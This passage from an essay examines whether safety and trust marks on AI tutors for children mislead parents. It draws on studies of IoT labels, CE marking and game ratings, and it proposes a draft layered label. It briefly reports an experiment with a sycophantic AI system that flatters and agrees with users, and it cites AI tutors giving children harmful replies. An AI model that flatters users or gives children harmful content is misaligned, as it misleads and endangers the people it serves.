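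A mark with no explanation also leaves buyers to guess what it covers. *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers* (Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini, 2024) points out that shoppers may make assumptions about a security label and have no reason to suspect they are wrong. For example, a thermostat with a security mark might contain a microphone that the buyer doesn't expect.

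Nobody seems to have tested whether parents think a privacy seal on an AI tutor also covers what the tutor tells a child. Many parents probably assume it does, especially when a maker's announcement mentions safety and privacy together, as Buddy.ai's did.

### Reading a minimum as "safe"

Governments sometimes encourage this mistake. When the White House (2025) launched the US Cyber Trust Mark, it said the label would assure consumers that a device was "cybersafe". In the same announcement, the testing organisation Consumer Reports described the mark more modestly, as showing that devices meet "fundamental cybersecurity standards", though a device that meets them can still be hacked.

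The CE mark has the same problem. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) warned that buyers cannot assume a CE-marked product is safe. It reported that authorities had to withdraw an average of 800 such products a year from the European market. Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, tells the public that CE is not a safety certificate, "in contradiction to the wider public opinion".

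In the OPSS survey, 72% of respondents believed that regulations ensure products sold in the UK are generally safe. One e-bike owner in a focus group took safety for granted because the bikes "have passed tests before sale in this country", but many products with a self-declared mark have had no independent testing.

A chatbot can meet a strict minimum standard and still carry a risk that many parents wouldn't expect if they took its mark to mean "safe". Suppose a scheme certifies only tutors that give a harmful reply in at most one conversation in 1,000. A child who has 500 conversations a year with a tutor at that limit has a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, if each conversation carries the same risk.

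People in these surveys expect marked products to be safe, but the surveys don't measure how much of that belief comes from the mark. To find out, a researcher could show some parents an AI tutor with a mark and others the same tutor without one, then ask both groups how many harmful replies they expect from it in a year.

### Watching the child less closely

A parent who reads a child's conversations with an AI tutor every week might stop once the tutor has a certificate. This is potentially the most harmful mistake about what a mark means, and the evidence for it is the weakest. No published experiment seems to have tested it with AI products.

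The closest evidence in the OPSS research is indirect and comes from four focus groups, with only 36 people in total, who discussed e-bikes and e-scooters. Most of those who left theirs charging unattended felt they had no reason to worry, particularly if they had bought a reputable brand. They were talking about brands and batteries, not safety marks on AI products. Some may also have been careless and used the brand as an excuse afterwards.

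A mark can relax parents only if it raises their trust, and the evidence that AI certificates do so is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels made people trust AI more and another in which they had no detectable effect. One proposed explanation is that labels raise trust most for moderately trustworthy systems and little for those at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews similarly mixed results for other products, though seals on shopping websites raised trust in one study.

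People may also change what they think of a product without changing how they act. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic AI system, meaning one that flatters and agrees with its users. Participants saw either no label or one of three: a notice that the system was AI, a notice that it was sycophantic, or a warning about the effects of sycophancy.

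The plain notice had no detectable effect. The other two slightly reduced moral trust in the system, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. But the labels did little to reduce the influence of the AI's advice, and users felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a label. If teenagers react the same way, a warning about emotional dependence might do little for those most at risk of it.

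This experiment also suggests that researchers can't establish whether a mark makes parents less careful just by asking them. A better study would give several hundred families the same tutor, show the mark to a random half, and count how often parents open the conversation log over a school term.

### Judging products without a mark

In experiments, people have tended to give unmarked products the benefit of the doubt, although small companies fear that buyers will treat such products as dangerous.

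In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German-speaking adults 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness and others with no label. Trust, acceptance and willingness to use a product rose from red to yellow to green. Products without a label scored about the same as those with a yellow one. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports the same pattern for data security labels in an earlier experiment with 102 people.

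Participants in the 2026 experiment read short descriptions of seven criteria for trustworthy AI. They trusted products with a green label even though Pfeuffer never told them how well a product had to do to earn one. This is some of the best evidence that people accept a grade without knowing the threshold behind it. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of labels, because participants saw all the colours in quick succession and had little else to judge by.

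Cranor and colleagues describe a related experiment in which people had a financial reason to state honestly what they would pay for an internet-connected device. Shoppers paid a premium for a device with a good security and privacy label. But they preferred an unlabelled device to one with a bad label, because they didn't believe the unlabelled one could be as bad. Makers of poor products therefore do better by leaving the label off, so Cranor and colleagues recommend moving towards compulsory labels.

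*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple experiment in which one player decided whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the players receiving the information weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Parents get very little feedback about what a chatbot tells their child, so this result weakens the argument that a voluntary mark will spread because buyers turn against products without it. VoxEU, summarising research on disclosure, advises policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence".

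The small companies' fear has some basis, because buyers in the pricing experiment paid less for an unlabelled device than for one with a good label. A careful maker that can't afford certification would lose some sales, even if few parents thought its product dangerous.

### How film and game ratings have performed

The American film industry has rated its films since 1968, and the ESRB, which also runs one of the privacy seals, has rated games since 1994, so researchers have had time to compare these ratings with what children see.

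In *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, Haninger and Thompson (2004) randomly chose 81 console games rated T (for teenagers) and played each for at least an hour. They compared what they saw with the content descriptors on the box, such as "violence" or "blood".

| Content | Games in which the researchers saw it | Games in which a descriptor matched |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 79 | 77 |
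| Blood | 34 | 22 |
| Sexual themes | 22 | 16 |
| Profanity | 22 | 14 |
| Alcohol, tobacco or other drugs | 12 | 1 |

In 39 of the games (48%), the researchers saw something that could have justified a descriptor the ESRB had not assigned. Only seven games had a descriptor for something the researchers didn't see, which may have appeared later in the game. A descriptor on the box was therefore a good sign that the content was there, but parents couldn't rely on the box to list everything. Some of the omissions may reflect different thresholds, since the ESRB could reasonably have thought a glimpse of a wine glass too minor to mention.

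Games rated M, for players aged 17 and over, were labelled less completely. Thompson and colleagues sampled a quarter of the 147 M-rated console games (Harvard Gazette, 2006), and 81% of the sample had unlabelled content (HealthDay, *Video Games Labels May Omit Some Violent Content*). These omissions matter less to a parent who has already ruled out M-rated games for a ten-year-old.

Age ratings raise a further problem, because parents have to agree with the rater about what suits each age. For *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings*, Walsh and Gentile (2001) trained 55 adults, mostly parents and grandparents, to judge 276 films, 253 television programmes and 166 games. At least five people judged each one, and their averaged judgements gave it a green, yellow or red light for each age group.

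The panels almost always agreed with the industry about what was unsuitable for children, but they were much stricter about what was suitable. They gave only half of G-rated (general audience) films a green light for ages 3 to 7. For ages 13 to 17, they gave a green light to 60% of PG-13 films, 43% of T-rated games and 15% of TV-14 programmes.

The judges weren't a random sample, because they had answered newspaper advertisements for paid work. Walsh and Gentile also worked for an institute that published the judges' ratings in competition with the industry's. But when the institute surveyed a random sample of 600 parents, 87% agreed with its ratings. A fairer objection is that a film for general audiences isn't necessarily meant to suit a three-year-old.

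What a rating means can also change over time. The paediatrician Cori Cross, writing for parents in *Age-Appropriate Media*, says studies show that film ratings have become more lenient, and that films with the same rating can differ widely even within a year. A parent who remembers PG films from childhood may be surprised by what a PG film contains now. The meaning of an AI mark could change much faster if its owner revises the standard every year but keeps the same logo.

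Many parents don't use ratings consistently. Walsh and Gentile cite a survey in which 69% of parents always used ratings to choose films, but only 25% did for games and 15% for television. About a decade later, Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study* reported that 48% regularly used film ratings, 34% game ratings and 31% television ratings. The questions differed, so the figures don't show a trend. Only 5% to 6% of parents thought the ratings were always accurate. If parents disagree about suitable ages, that is a good reason to describe the content as well as give an age. Gentile, who led the later study, went further and concluded that such disagreement must make age ratings invalid, but a rating can still help parents whose views are close to the rater's.

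The ESRB missed content in games even though, apart from updates and online play, a game is largely fixed at release and a patient rater could see nearly all of it. A chatbot's content isn't fixed, so a descriptor such as "no sexual content" would be a prediction about future conversations.

### What the law forbids

Sellers cause some misunderstandings, and the law can deal with many of those. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans traders from displaying a trust mark or quality mark without authorisation, and from falsely claiming that an organisation has approved a product. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine an offender up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Even an accurate statement can break the rules if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect what they buy. A company that printed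 a management-system certificate under the words "safe for your child" would risk breaking the law.

The FTC applies America's general ban on deceptive marketing to seals. In 2017 it settled with Moonlight Slumber, a baby mattress maker that had advertised a "Green Safety Shield" without disclosing that it had awarded the shield to itself.

These laws do little about misunderstandings the seller hasn't encouraged. Business Companion, a guidance site for British traders, notes that a self-declared CE or UKCA mark usually looks the same as one backed by an outside assessor. A maker who prints the correct mark and adds no claims hasn't deceived buyers, even if most of them think a laboratory tested the product.

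### Four ways to label an AI tutor

The scheme owner can prevent some of the remaining mistakes through the design of the label.

| Design | Main advantage | Likely misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass mark | Quick to recognise | "Everything about it is safe" |
| Graded levels | A poor grade is visible, and makers have a reason to improve | "Green means no risk" |
| Age band | Helps a parent choose for a particular child | "My child is bright, so the lower limit doesn't apply" |
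| Layered label | Shows the scope, date and results | Parents may never open the second layer |

Pfeuffer prefers graded labels to a single pass mark, because a product with no pass mark may have failed or may never have applied. A yellow label shows that someone assessed the product. But grades only help if makers have to display the bad ones. In the 2025 experiment, labels in words produced more trust than coloured labels conveying the same information, so a scheme could raise trust by changing the label's format without making any tutor safer.

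The age warning was by far the best understood of the toy marks OPSS tested, which is encouraging for age bands on AI products. The warning is a prohibition, which may be easier to grasp than a recommendation, so "Not for under-10s" may work better than "10+", though researchers would have to test that.

The layered label has the most direct evidence. *Ask the Experts* (2020) consulted 22 privacy and security specialists about connected devices and divided the important facts between a short label and a longer online one. All 15 consumers who were shown a prototype understood the short label. Some struggled with the longer one but still wanted it, partly to look up unfamiliar terms.

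*Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?*, a larger study, tested three labels of varying detail on 518 buyers of connected devices. Participants preferred the two more detailed labels and used them correctly. Few scanned the QR code on the simplest one, and explaining its purpose made only a modest difference. The OPSS survey found similar preferences in Britain, where 55% wanted safety information on the product itself and 9% wanted it through a QR code. Any exclusion that could change a parent's decision therefore belongs on the first layer. An AI tutor's label would normally appear on a screen, where the second layer is one tap away, so more people might open it than would scan a code in a shop.

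### A draft label

A layered label for an invented AI tutor might read like this. A parent would see the first six lines before signing up and the rest after tapping the link.

| Text | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| **Checked for ages 10 to 12. Not for younger children.** | A prohibition is hard to misread, and the narrow band matches the ages the testers played |
| **An outside assessor tested what it tells children about self-harm, sex and dangerous activities.** | Parents learn the scope and won't mistake this for a privacy seal |
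| **Nobody has tested whether children become attached to it or learn more with it.** | Otherwise parents may take silence as good news, as with missing game descriptors |
| **It can still give harmful replies. Keep checking your child's conversations.** | This counters the belief that certified means safe, and the temptation to stop supervising |
| **Tested: version 4.2, 3 March 2027. Ends 3 September 2027, or sooner if the AI model changes.** | A result for one version may be wrong for the next |
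| **See the results** | Schools, journalists and curious parents can check the claims |
| Self-harm: 3,000 test conversations, 2 with harmful replies. The true rate could be as high as 2 in 1,000. | The number of tests shows how much the result deserves to be trusted |
| Schoolwork: 3,000 ordinary questions, 24 wrongly refused. | A tutor that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect |
| Tested in English on a child's account with the standard settings. | Results may not apply to a Polish speaker, or to a child using a parent's account |
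| Assessor, standard and its year, certificate number. The maker paid for this test. | Parents can look up the certificate, notice a revised standard and know who paid |
| Problems confirmed since the test: 1, fixed on 9 May 2027. Report a problem. | Real use reveals faults that the tests missed |

The wording is deliberately plain. When researchers asked 1,505 people about the privacy labels on Apple's apps in 2023, many had trouble with terms such as "diagnostics" and "identifiers". Parents would have at least as much trouble with "adversarial robustness" on an AI tutor.

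Makers will object to the label's length. Device companies raised the same objection with Cranor and colleagues, arguing that packaging has too little room and that printed details go out of date. Both points are fair for a toy's box, which might carry only the age, the main exclusion and a code. They are much weaker for an app, because its maker can correct the label in minutes.

The line about checking conversations is the one most likely to fail, given how little the warnings about sycophantic AI changed people's behaviour. A weekly message with a link to the child's log might work better. A scheme owner should test these options on parents before launch. For example, it could show 300 parents the plain logo and another 300 the draft label, then ask both groups whether a certified tutor can still give harmful advice. If 60% of parents would answer correctly with the logo and 72% with the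 label, a test of that size would have a nearly 90% chance of detecting the difference.

### When imperfect information beats none

A scheme's defenders can reply that parents choose AI tutors anyway, and that even a flawed mark is better than an advertisement. The older ratings partly support this argument. The ESRB's descriptors worked well for parents trying to avoid violent games, because the violence descriptor was nearly always there when it should have been, but they badly misled parents trying to avoid games with alcohol and drugs.

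A safety mark helps children if safe products are more likely than unsafe ones to carry it, which wasn't always true of privacy seals, and if parents don't relax too much. Suppose an uncertified tutor gives a child ten harmful replies a year, and a parent notices half of them and talks them through with the child, so five go unnoticed. A certified tutor gives six, so if the parent stays just as watchful, three go unnoticed. But if the parent relaxes and notices only one in ten, 5.4 go unnoticed, and the child is slightly worse off with the safer product. In this example, the mark helps as long as the parent notices more than about 17% of the certified tutor's harmful replies.

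A new mark can also make the existing ones harder to understand. The European Commission (2008) considered a voluntary safety mark for consumer products and found that it would overlap with the CE mark and confuse buyers. A talking bear might soon carry a CE mark for its materials, a privacy seal for its recordings and an AI mark for its conversation. Labelling errors can also weaken trust in a mark. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that users' trust in the labels was fragile once mislabelling occurred.
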